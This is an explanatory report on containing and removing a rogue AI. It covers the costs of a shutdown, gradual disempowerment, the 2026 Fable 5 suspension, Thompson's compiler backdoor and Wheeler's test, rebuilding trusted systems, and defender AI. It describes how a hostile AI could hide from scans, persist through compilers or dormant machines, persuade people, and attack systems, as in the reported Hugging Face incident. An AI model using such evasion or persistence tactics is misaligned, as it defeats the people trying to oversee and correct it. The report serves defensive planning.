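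Skills can fade while the old equipment is still there. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations done without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The two groups contained different patients, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared within months, and the electricity firm's staff have had years to lose their skills.

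A firm can also depend on an AI that it doesn't use, because its suppliers do. Suppose one firm in ten can't operate without a particular AI, and a hospital has 20 essential suppliers. If the suppliers' choices are independent, switching off the AI has an 88 per cent chance of stopping at least one of them. Bank regulators have begun to worry about such links. According to IBTimes UK's *Regulators Ramp up Scrutiny on Banks* (2026), American and European regulators are looking harder at how banks use AI, at their outside providers and at their ability to recover from cyberattacks.

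Finally, some people will oppose shutting down a widely used AI. A shutdown would immediately and almost certainly deprive its developer of revenue and its customers of products they had built on it. The benefit, avoiding a disaster that might never have happened, would be spread thinly over everyone else. In most political disputes of this kind, the people facing the certain loss organise better than those who would benefit.

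### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future in this way without any AI trying to take it from them. It says that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Employers have to pay workers because they need them, and governments have some reason to look after the people who pay taxes and serve in the army.

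If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, competition would push each firm and government to use it, and the second reason would weaken. People would then earn less and matter less to those in power, so they would find it harder to defend the votes and choices that the first reason depends on. The systems also affect one another. For example, firms that run on AI could lobby for laws that favour more use of it, while AI-made media could influence what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent.

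In this account, the managers of the electricity firm leave the agents on because switching them off would certainly cause a blackout today, while the danger of leaving them on is uncertain and in the future. They could make the same choice every year for the same reason, and each year a shutdown would cause a worse blackout. No AI has to deceive anyone or resist a shutdown for this to happen. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of accidental loss of control "slow capture".

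The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that economic weakness leads to political weakness. Most pensioners don't work, yet in many countries they are politically powerful because they vote and own property. They are only a partial counterexample, since their societies still need workers. AI advisers that served their users faithfully might also help people notice that they were losing power and organise against it. But the shutdown problem can arise even if the full theory is not true. It arises as soon as switching the AI off would cause more hardship than people are willing to accept, which could happen while they still have every legal right to switch it off.

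### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had released them on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for finding weaknesses in software before attackers did.

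The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control, a rule about which foreigners may have access to a technology, and it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* says the company had 90 minutes to do so.

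The government said it was concerned about misuse by people. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which less capable models could also find. Neither model had escaped, and neither did anything to stay available.

Anthropic, its customers and security specialists opposed the ban on the models. By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift it (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). Anthropic's executives negotiated with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). These objectors may well have been right about this flaw. But officials would hear much the same objections from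 the same people if the danger were real, so they would need a way to tell whether it was.

On 26 June the government allowed US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. An unnamed source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. McCann (2026) counts this as a 19-day suspension in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. The restored Fable 5 came with a new filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

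The documented disruption was small. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and new ones started on other Claude models, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software failed until somebody switched them to a different model.

Neehar Pathare, head of the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, makes the most dramatic claim. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, he says that Indian firms had to return to older tools and manual checks, so fixing a software weakness would take weeks instead of hours. It is doubtful that this happened, because the models had been out for three days and Pathare also says that banks were still designing systems around them. There seems to be no public estimate of what the suspension cost.

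But some large banks were already coming to depend on AI. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported in May that a handful of the largest American banks were using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find security weaknesses. It was finding hundreds to thousands of them, and in some cases banks were fixing in days what they might once have left for weeks. If attackers get similar tools, a bank that loses its own can't safely go back to leaving weaknesses unfixed for weeks.

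### The CrowdStrike outage

A software failure in 2024 did much more measurable damage. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers and kept them from restarting. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft's.

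Repair took far longer than 78 minutes because technicians had to start many of the machines one at a time in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike said about 97 per cent of its Windows software was running again after six days. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes.

Both cases probably understate the harm of a general AI shutdown. In June 2026, users lost a model that was three days old and could switch to another immediately. CrowdStrike's customers lost machines they depended on, but they knew within hours what was wrong and expected to get everything back. If governments shut off a rogue AI, its users could not count on its return. They would have to find another way to do the job, perhaps with staff who had never done it, while their suppliers and customers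 were doing the same.

The CrowdStrike figures could also overstate the harm from switching off an AI. That failure came without warning in the middle of the night in America, whereas officials planning a shutdown might be able to give hospitals a few days to prepare. The outage also stopped whole computers. An airline that lost only its AI would still have its booking system, unless the AI ran that too.

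### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials set a damage threshold for each of the more severe classes of containment, which restrict or shut down infrastructure. Each threshold should be of roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage that the containment itself would cause. Containment would be warranted once the damage to society passes the threshold.

Read literally, the rule could make officials wait too long. They should compare the cost of the shutdown with the expected future damage it would prevent, because a shutdown can't undo past damage. If an AI has caused $2 trillion in damage and has finished doing harm, a $1.5 trillion shutdown gains nothing. If it has caused $100 billion in damage so far and far worse is coming, waiting for the total to reach $1.5 trillion would be a mistake.

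Gruetzemacher gives no formula, but a simple version would say that a shutdown is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c × t

where p is the chance of a disaster without the shutdown, q is the chance that the shutdown would prevent it, L is the loss in that disaster, c is the daily cost of the shutdown and t is its length in days.

Suppose a shutdown lasts 30 days and costs $50 billion a day, somewhat more than half of daily US economic output, for a total of $1.5 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and the shutdown would certainly prevent it, the disaster would have to cause more than $15 trillion in losses to justify the cost. If the shutdown had only a 50 per cent chance of working, the losses would have to exceed $30 trillion.

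The threshold rises if eradication is slow, because containment has to last longer. It also rises as people depend more on the AI. The table shows what happens if the shutdown lasts three times as long, or if the daily cost has grown by 20 per cent a year for five years.

| Case | Cost per day | Length | Total cost | Loss needed at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 billion | 30 days | $1.5 trillion | $15 trillion |
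| Slow eradication | $50 billion | 90 days | $4.5 trillion | $45 trillion |
| Five years of growing dependence | $124 billion | 30 days | $3.7 trillion | $37 trillion |
| Both | $124 billion | 90 days | $11.2 trillion | $112 trillion |

The last figure is close to everything the world produces in a year. All these numbers are invented, and a constant daily cost is unrealistic because costs could climb in the second month as stocks of food and medicine ran out, or fall as people found other ways to work.

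The example also shows a problem with waiting for better evidence. If the cost of a shutdown grows by 20 per cent a year, it doubles in a little under four years. The estimated chance of disaster would have to double in that time too, just to keep the case for a shutdown as strong as it was. An AI that causes no alarm for a decade could become practically impossible to switch off, even though nobody decided to make it permanent.

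The rule is least helpful for the worst outcomes. Nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and in the original example that difference raises the loss needed to justify a shutdown from $15 trillion to $150 trillion. A permanent loss of human control also has no obvious dollar value. The calculation is probably more useful for choosing between limited measures, such as shutting down one cloud region or five.

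### Food during a long shutdown

A long shutdown of networks or power would threaten the food supply, an effect researchers have studied more than most others. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models international trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide about 60 per cent of the calories people eat. In one scenario, a worldwide loss of infrastructure leaves farmers short of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Harvests fall, exporting countries have less to sell, and most countries lose between a quarter and a half of their imports of these crops.

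That is less severe than the study's other scenario, in which soot from a nuclear war blocks sunlight and most countries lose at least half of their imports. But the model includes only the effect of smaller harvests. It leaves out ports that can't unload ships and buyers who can't pay, which would be the earlier problems after a network shutdown. On the other hand, a 30-day shutdown might end before it had much effect on the harvest. The study is therefore a better guide to a long loss of power than to the removal of a single AI.

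Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start preparing, because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no state has acted on this research. Some countries have made relevant preparations for older reasons, such as Switzerland and Finland, which keep emergency food stocks that would last for months. These stocks lower c in the formula whatever the cause of the emergency, but they are of limited use if the lorries that deliver the food depend on the AI for their routes and fuel.

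### Manual work, substitutes and staged withdrawal

Going back to manual work can succeed if the people and equipment needed for it are still available. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity distributors. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most customers had electricity again within six hours. The distributors still had crews who knew how to do this and switches that worked without a computer, but a more automated firm might have had neither.

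Gruetzemacher wants people to keep a physical means, which no cyberattack could bypass, of shutting down large power systems. That would be useful, but turning a grid off is much easier than running it. The electricity firm would need about five trained people to keep a single control desk staffed day and night, allowing for holidays and sickness, so one veteran who remembers the old method is not enough. The Polish study suggests they would also need regular practice. Running the grid without the agents for one day a month would provide some practice and show managers which other systems had come to depend on the agents.

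For many tasks, manual work would be too slow, and a substitute system would be more realistic. The users who moved from Fable 5 to another Claude model had one ready. In a real loss of control, though, a model from the same developer might have the same fault, so a model from a different developer or a simpler program without AI would be safer. Competitors might lack the capacity to take over. If an AI did 40 per cent of an industry's work, they would have to expand by two-thirds to replace it. They might also be under restrictions themselves. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

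Staged withdrawal gives people time to train staff and build substitutes. Countries took a similar approach to CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries ended most uses by 1996 but made exceptions for essential ones such as asthma inhalers, which took many years longer to replace.

The essential uses of a rogue AI may also be the most dangerous. If officials removed the AI from shops first and from the power grid last, it would stay longest where it could do the most harm. Restoring access to the most essential users first raises the same difficulty. After the June suspension, the organisations that run critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Withdrawal in stages also gives an adversarial AI advance warning, so it works much better when the problem is over-reliance than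 when the AI is hostile.

Whether it is better to withdraw the AI slowly depends on the risk of a disaster in the meantime. Suppose a withdrawal over one year would cost $0.3 trillion, a sudden shutdown $1.5 trillion, and a disaster $15 trillion. The slower method saves $1.2 trillion, so it is better only if the chance of a disaster during that year is below 8 per cent. A year would also give the AI's defenders time to have the withdrawal cancelled, so officials would have to finish the first stages early enough that reversing them was no longer easier than continuing.

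## How can computers be trusted again after a hostile AI has controlled them?

Whether people remove a rogue AI suddenly or in stages, they will have to rebuild with computers that it may have controlled. A check run on one of these computers can't prove that the computer is clean, because the check relies on software that the AI may have altered. Suppose the electricity firm in the hypothetical case scans a server for traces of the agents. The scanner gets its list of files from the operating system, the software that manages files and hardware. If the agents altered the operating system, it can leave their files off the list, and the scan will find nothing.

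Technicians can avoid this problem by removing the disk and reading it on another computer. But then they have to trust that computer, its software, and the computers its suppliers used.

### Inherited trust

The problem is most fundamental in compilers, which translate human-readable source code into the binary code that machines run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to hide a flaw in a compiler so that no trace of it remains in any source code. The method relies on the fact that programmers often use the old version of a compiler to compile the new one.

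He first gave a harmless example. A programmer wants a compiler to understand the symbol "\v", which stands for the character with code 11. She writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. She can then replace the number with "\v" in the source, because the compiler she now has already turns that symbol into 11. Later versions inherit the number from the binary code of earlier ones, though it no longer appears in the source.

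Thompson then used the same method for an attack. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. He also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original source code. A programmer could then read every line, find nothing wrong, recompile everything and still get a login program that accepted his password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

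Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes online, reports that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte every time it compiled itself. If the second account is right, a small slip exposed the attack, but defenders couldn't count on an AI making a similar slip, because an attacker can plant several hidden alterations in case one fails.

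Attackers have already used a simpler version. In 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds swapped a file each time the company built its product, leaving the stored source code clean. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered product. That attack didn't copy itself into new compilers, so it ended once the company had a clean build system.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that can detect an attack like Thompson's. Many specialists had thought for about thirty years that this was impossible. The test needs a second, unrelated compiler and is based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998.

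Suppose the electricity firm wants to check compiler A and has its source code. In the simplest case, where A was built from that same source code, the test has four steps:

1. Compile A's source code with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the firm has the right source code and settings. A corrupted compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile A's source code with the second compiler, T. Call the result B. B will be a different file from A, because T translates code in its own way, but it should do the same job.
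3. Compile A's source code again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden code, A and B follow the same instructions, so they should compile the same source code into identical files. If A has hidden code, B won't have it, because T compiled B from the clean source code, so the final file will differ from A. If an older compiler built A, the second step uses that compiler's source code instead.

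Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means the source code and binary correspond. He also applied the method to four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

The test assumes that T interprets the source code as A's developers intended, and that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Even a timestamp in the output can make the comparison fail. People must also read the source code, because the binaries can match even when the source itself contains malicious instructions. An attacker could put such instructions in one release to corrupt the binary, then remove them from the next release's source, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

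After an AI disaster, the hardest assumption to satisfy would be that T and the machine running it don't contain the same hidden code as A. Wheeler argues that the defender has the advantage, because an attacker has to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose, with matching effects, and the defender could even write a new one in secret. If three compilers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of matching corruption, all three would have it only 0.1 per cent of the time.

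If an AI had been inside many software companies at once, the chances that different compilers were compromised would be far from independent. An old compiler on its original disk, stored since before the AI existed, would therefore be better evidence than three compilers downloaded after the disaster. Wheeler recommends this kind of "diversity in time", along with using a different type of processor and an isolated machine. He compares a successful test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

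### Small roots of trust

Every check has to start from a root of trust, a component that people assume is sound and use to check the others. A smaller, simpler root of trust is easier to inspect.

Software is bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a ready-made binary that nobody can build from source code, according to GNU Guix's *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%*. Guix, the GNU project's free system for building and distributing software, used to start from about 250 megabytes of such binaries, which GNU considered practically impossible to audit. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how its developers replaced the compiler binaries with a 357-byte program. A person reading one byte a second could finish that program in six minutes, but would need nearly eight years without a break to read 250 megabytes.

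A program called hex0 turns pairs of typed hexadecimal digits into the corresponding bytes. Its source code is its own binary typed out with comments, so a patient person can compare the two by hand. Developers use hex0 to build a slightly more capable tool, which they use to build the next one. After several rounds, GNU Guix has a simple C compiler, which it can use to build ordinary software.

Guix still needs a larger ready-made program to direct the build, as well as a working processor. Thompson warned that flaws in microcode, the instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler thinks his test could work on chips in principle, but testers would have to show that two chips are the same, perhaps with an electron microscope. This is difficult because real chips contain small defects and manufacturers keep many details of their layouts secret. A successful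 test of one chip would also give no assurance about the next one from the same factory. However, Wheeler considers self-perpetuating attacks through hardware much less likely than attacks through software, because they are harder to carry out and attackers have easier options.

### The order of a rebuild

Software at each level of a computer can deceive the software above it, so a rebuild should generally start at the bottom. A reasonable order is:

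1. Independent communications. Responders need radios, couriers or separate lines that the AI can't monitor. They also need code words agreed in person, since an AI could imitate a colleague's voice.
2. Trusted hardware. A few machines with a known history, preferably in storage since before the AI spread, can serve as an isolated workshop for building everything else.
3. Firmware. This is the built-in software that starts a machine and runs parts such as its disks and network cards. Technicians should write clean firmware directly to the chips where they can, because a compromised machine could fake its own update.
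4. Operating systems. Technicians install these from checked copies and close the flaws that let the AI in.
5. Identities and keys. People replace their passwords and digital keys at this point, because an AI could steal a new password typed into a compromised machine.
6. Data. Staff restore records and compare them with paper copies or with other organisations' records. If an AI began altering bank balances six months before the disaster, every backup since then could contain the errors.
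7. Reconnection. Small groups of machines rejoin the network under close monitoring.

NIST's current guidance supports several of these steps. In the 2025 revision described earlier, Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and verifying restored systems before returning them to normal service. They also recommend using set criteria to declare recovery over, which would help keep managers from declaring success when the AI is only dormant.

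NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* of 2018 call on manufacturers to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect corruption and provide a way to restore a good version. Each function depends on a root of trust, such as fixed code in a chip that checks the digital signature on an update. Many older devices lack these protections. A valid signature shows only that someone with the manufacturer's key signed the update, so an AI that had stolen the key could sign its own firmware.

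The electricity firm would therefore need its suppliers to recover first. A manufacturer has to rebuild the systems that hold its signing keys before its customers can safely accept updates, and it depends on its own suppliers too. Governments could shorten the wait by choosing a few manufacturers in advance and helping them keep an offline copy of everything they need to start again.

### Maersk's recovery from NotPetya

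The Danish shipping company Maersk did this kind of rebuild in 2017. On 27 June, malicious software called NotPetya spread through a hacked update for a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped computers around the world. Western governments blamed the Russian military. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Meanwhile, staff handled about 80 per cent of the normal shipping volume by hand. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

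Maersk's recovery depended on one surviving machine. The company had about 150 domain controllers, servers that record who may use which parts of the network. The controllers copied their data to one another, so the company had no separate backup, and NotPetya wiped all but one. The survivor was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Its connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery centre in England, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to London.

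Maersk's server in Ghana survived the NotPetya attack because a power cut happened to have taken it offline. A patient AI could have waited for the server to come back online, or corrupted its data without wiping it. To have dependable backups, people have to keep them offline deliberately and test them.

Maersk also had a lot of outside help. Its staff used WhatsApp on their personal phones and bought new laptops from shops, and the consultancy Deloitte sent about 200 people. No intruder tried to disrupt the rebuilding. Even so, some staff worked for nearly two months to finish restoring the company's software.

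### Salt Typhoon

Removing an opponent who wants to stay takes much longer. A group of hackers that Western companies call Salt Typhoon, and that the US government links to China, broke into American telephone companies. The intrusions became public in autumn 2024, and by the end of that year the White House had counted nine victims. The technology company Cisco found that the hackers had kept access to one network for more than three years. They often logged in with stolen passwords, which made them hard to tell from ordinary staff.

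In December 2024, an American cybersecurity official said it was impossible to predict when the hackers would be completely out. Officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, which protect a conversation even if someone controls the network that carries it. Later that month, AT&T said it could detect no activity by the hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the incident.

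In July 2025, a senior FBI official, Brett Leatherman, said the hackers were largely contained and dormant in the telephone networks. In the terms used for rogue AI, the companies had contained the hackers but not eradicated them. In August, the FBI said the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. The United States and its allies advised victims to learn the full extent of an intrusion before acting, because a partial clean-up could alert the hackers and make them harder to remove. By the end of 2025, no American agency had publicly confirmed that the hackers were gone from every network.

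The clean-up was slow even though the hackers were human and most of the telephone system kept working. An AI could presumably hide in more places at once. But the telephone companies had commercial reasons to avoid long outages and expensive replacements, and governments might override those reasons after a disaster.

### Cleaning or replacing hardware

Senator Mark Warner said in November 2024 that expelling Salt Typhoon would require replacing thousands of old routers and switches. Replacement is safer than cleaning when an intruder may have changed firmware that technicians can't read or rewrite independently. It also makes sense when a device no longer receives security updates, because whatever let the intruder in will still be there after cleaning.

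In June 2023, the security company Barracuda told customers to replace its hacked email security devices immediately, even if they had installed the latest fixes. The hackers had responded to the company's repairs by planting more malicious software on some devices to keep their access.

Whether to clean or replace a machine also depends on what it does. Suppose a server that holds a power company's keys costs $500 to clean and $5,000 to replace, and missing a hidden intruder would cost $1 million. If the replacement is certain to be sound, replacing the server is worthwhile whenever cleaning has more than a 0.45 per cent chance of leaving an intruder behind. For an office PC that costs $100 to clean and $600 to replace, where a missed intruder would cost $20,000, the threshold is 2.5 per cent. It therefore makes sense to start by replacing the machines that hold keys or control equipment.

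### Machines that the cleaning misses

In a large clean-up, some compromised machines will almost certainly remain. If an AI has compromised 10 million machines and cleaning misses 0.1 per cent of them, 10,000 are left. An even chance of cleaning them all would require a failure rate of about 1 in 14 million.

Whether the outbreak dies out depends on how many clean machines each infected machine reinfects. If the average is 0.5, the 10,000 machines still infected will infect 5,000 others, which will infect 2,500, and so on. The outbreak ends after about 20,000 cases, including the original 10,000.

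If each infected machine infects an average of 1.5 others, the first 10,000 machines infect 15,000, which infect 22,500. After about 17 generations, the outbreak is back to 10 million machines. That would take about four months if each generation lasts a week, or 17 days if each lasts a day.

Better cleaning, like a more thorough shutdown, only delays the AI's return. If cleaning missed 0.01 per cent of the infected machines, and each of those infected 1.5 others on average, the AI would need about 23 generations of infection to regain its old size. Responders could get that average below one by finding and isolating more than a third of the infected machines before they infected others, or by closing the flaws that make reinfection possible. The Conficker computer worm lasted for years partly because many owners never repaired their machines.

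The model treats all machines alike, but a missed update server might reinfect thousands of others, while a missed home computer might reinfect none. The average number of machines reinfected by each missed one would also fall as the AI ran out of vulnerable machines, and could jump if the AI found a new flaw. Dormant copies could keep this average misleadingly low at first.

### A worldwide compromise

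Maersk could buy laptops, hire consultants and borrow other companies' messaging services because NotPetya had spared most of the world's computers. If a rogue AI had compromised computers everywhere, much of this help would be unavailable or suspect. A new laptop might contain firmware that the AI had altered at the factory. A downloaded software fix might come from a compromised server. Consultants would be busy with their own systems.

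Replacing everything would also be slow. Companies sell roughly 250 million PCs a year, so replacing a billion would take about four years even if the factories were working normally. Chip factories need computers to run, so the first clean chips would have to come from factories whose equipment could not yet be trusted.

Responders would still have some independent sources. In 2020, the software company GitHub stored a snapshot of about 21 terabytes of public source code on film in a disused mine in Svalbard. A rogue AI that appeared later could not have altered that film over a network. Old computers in cupboards and museums could run old compilers, and the computers would not need to be fast. Wheeler suggests that a few trusted organisations could run his test and publish a fingerprint of each sound program for others to compare with their own copies. A common kind of fingerprint is 64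 characters long, short enough for someone to read over a radio.

If organisations in several countries did this separately and got the same results, an AI could have falsified those results only by deceiving all of them in the same way. Responders could then build a small clean network and expand it. They might want AI models to help review the code, but would first need some reason to trust those models.

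### Limits that intelligence cannot overcome

Some of these steps assume that a capable AI can't break the safeguards people use. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose basing security on physical and mathematical limits that apply even to a system far more intelligent than people. They are responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they read as concluding that people have no tools that could reliably prevent catastrophe. They offer their view as a hypothesis and do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

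In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, and they add protections in response. They move their keys offline and shield their equipment so that its radio signals don't reveal anything. They then adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once.

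More computing power doesn't help to break a one-time pad, because every message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text. Most other encryption depends on the difficulty of a calculation. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years, but nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. However, someone has to deliver a one-time pad's key safely. That may be practical for emergency communications, because a courier could carry a one-terabyte drive with enough random data for 500 million messages of 2,000 characters.

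These limits protect the message only while it is travelling. If AIvan controls Alice's computer, it can read her words before she encrypts them, and if it controls the machine that generates the random key, it can keep a copy. The proposal can therefore preserve trust between a few computers that are already clean, but it can't make a computer trustworthy after an AI has controlled it.

Critics also point out that human attackers have defeated similar safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. A hostile AI would look for the same kind of human help. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that an AI might fail to persuade people and that each attempt risks exposing it. They recommend requiring several people to approve any important action.

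Requiring several people to agree gives some protection against a persuasive AI. If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one person, and three people must agree independently, it succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. But an AI that could try 1,000 separate groups of three would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. Colleagues also influence one another, so their decisions are rarely independent. The defence works better if there are only a few such groups and people report every suspicious approach.

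Gruetzemacher suggests applying the same principles to physical systems. Hardware would stop any robot that did not regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control. Restarting a power plant would require two people to authenticate themselves in person. However, nobody can yet test his assumption that systems that are secure today would also withstand a superintelligent AI.

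Vermeer and Heitzenrater are probably right that intelligence doesn't make an opponent all-powerful, but protecting a whole economy this way would be very hard. A hospital or bank has thousands of devices and suppliers, most of which rely on software that nobody has fully checked. The approach looks most useful for a small number of simple systems, such as emergency radios, offline backups and the machines that hold signing keys. Governments could build these before a disaster, while they still have suppliers they can trust.

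## Should other AI systems be used to remove it?

People probably couldn't remove a rogue AI from millions of computers by hand. If it had compromised 10 million machines and each took a technician two hours to check, 10,000 technicians would need a year to check them all, and the AI could meanwhile return to machines they had already cleaned. A defender AI, meaning one that people use to find, obstruct or remove a rogue AI, could work much faster.

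AI systems are already good at finding software flaws and analysing attacks, and a large clean-up would be hard to manage without them. Letting one break into machines and delete things on its own authority would be much riskier, because whatever went wrong with the first AI could also go wrong with the second.

### What defenders can already do

Much of the case for defender AI is about speed. AI agents can overwhelm the internet's defences by working through existing ways of hacking faster, without needing new ones, according to Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that what was new about the July attack on Hugging Face was the attacker's speed and autonomy. That is fairly good news for defenders, who often know what to look for and mainly lack the time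 to look everywhere.

Hugging Face's response to that attack is the best real example. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security alerts helped reveal the break-in. AI agents then read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They worked out the order of events, listed the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

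Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. A person spending one minute on each action would need about seven working weeks. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face's staff and agents had detected and stopped the activity on their systems before the two companies' teams made contact.

After the American models refused, Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen passwords in-house. The company advises other organisations to choose and vet such a model before they need one. GLM-5.2 also took over simulated Android devices in Anthropic's experiments, so defending and attacking may require much the same skills.

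AI systems can find and repair flaws in software. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which seven teams' systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied fixes for 11. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe.

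These repairs would be very important after a disaster because they can keep the number of copies of the AI from growing again. But a fix has no effect until a machine's owner installs it, and nobody was interfering with the systems in DARPA's contest.

Simple monitoring might prevent some disasters. Qasim Mithani, who runs the security company depthfirst, points out in The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* that OpenAI's monitoring was not active during the Hugging Face incident. It could have flagged the agents' behaviour more than a day before the break-in.

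### Sellers and planners

Many people who recommend defender AI also sell it. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that executives and researchers regard more AI as the surest answer to the security problems AI has caused. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for security work. The other specialists quoted in The Straits Times also work for security companies.

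Nvidia has announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and possibly quarantining them. But Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, so it gains when demand for them rises. Brad Gastwirth, a market analyst, told Bomey and Sabin that security agents running alongside ordinary ones create work for those chips "that did not previously exist". Giving every working agent a monitor of the same size would double the computing needed.

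These people may be right despite their commercial interest, and Hugging Face reached the same view as the victim of an attack. But that interest is a reason to want independent tests of how well a product works and what happens when it fails. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with a faulty update to a security product that had deep access to customers' machines so that it could protect them.

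*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expect it to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said it does not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

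The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow such an event. It prepares the companies for the political reaction more than for removing the AI. The report doesn't rule out separate technical plans. Curi writes that most security professionals think only AI can deal with the harm people do with freely downloadable models.

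The company whose model caused the disaster might also have the best defensive AI. An angry public might not accept a second AI from a company that had just lost control of the first. Governments would do well to decide in advance who may supply a defensive AI and who vets it.

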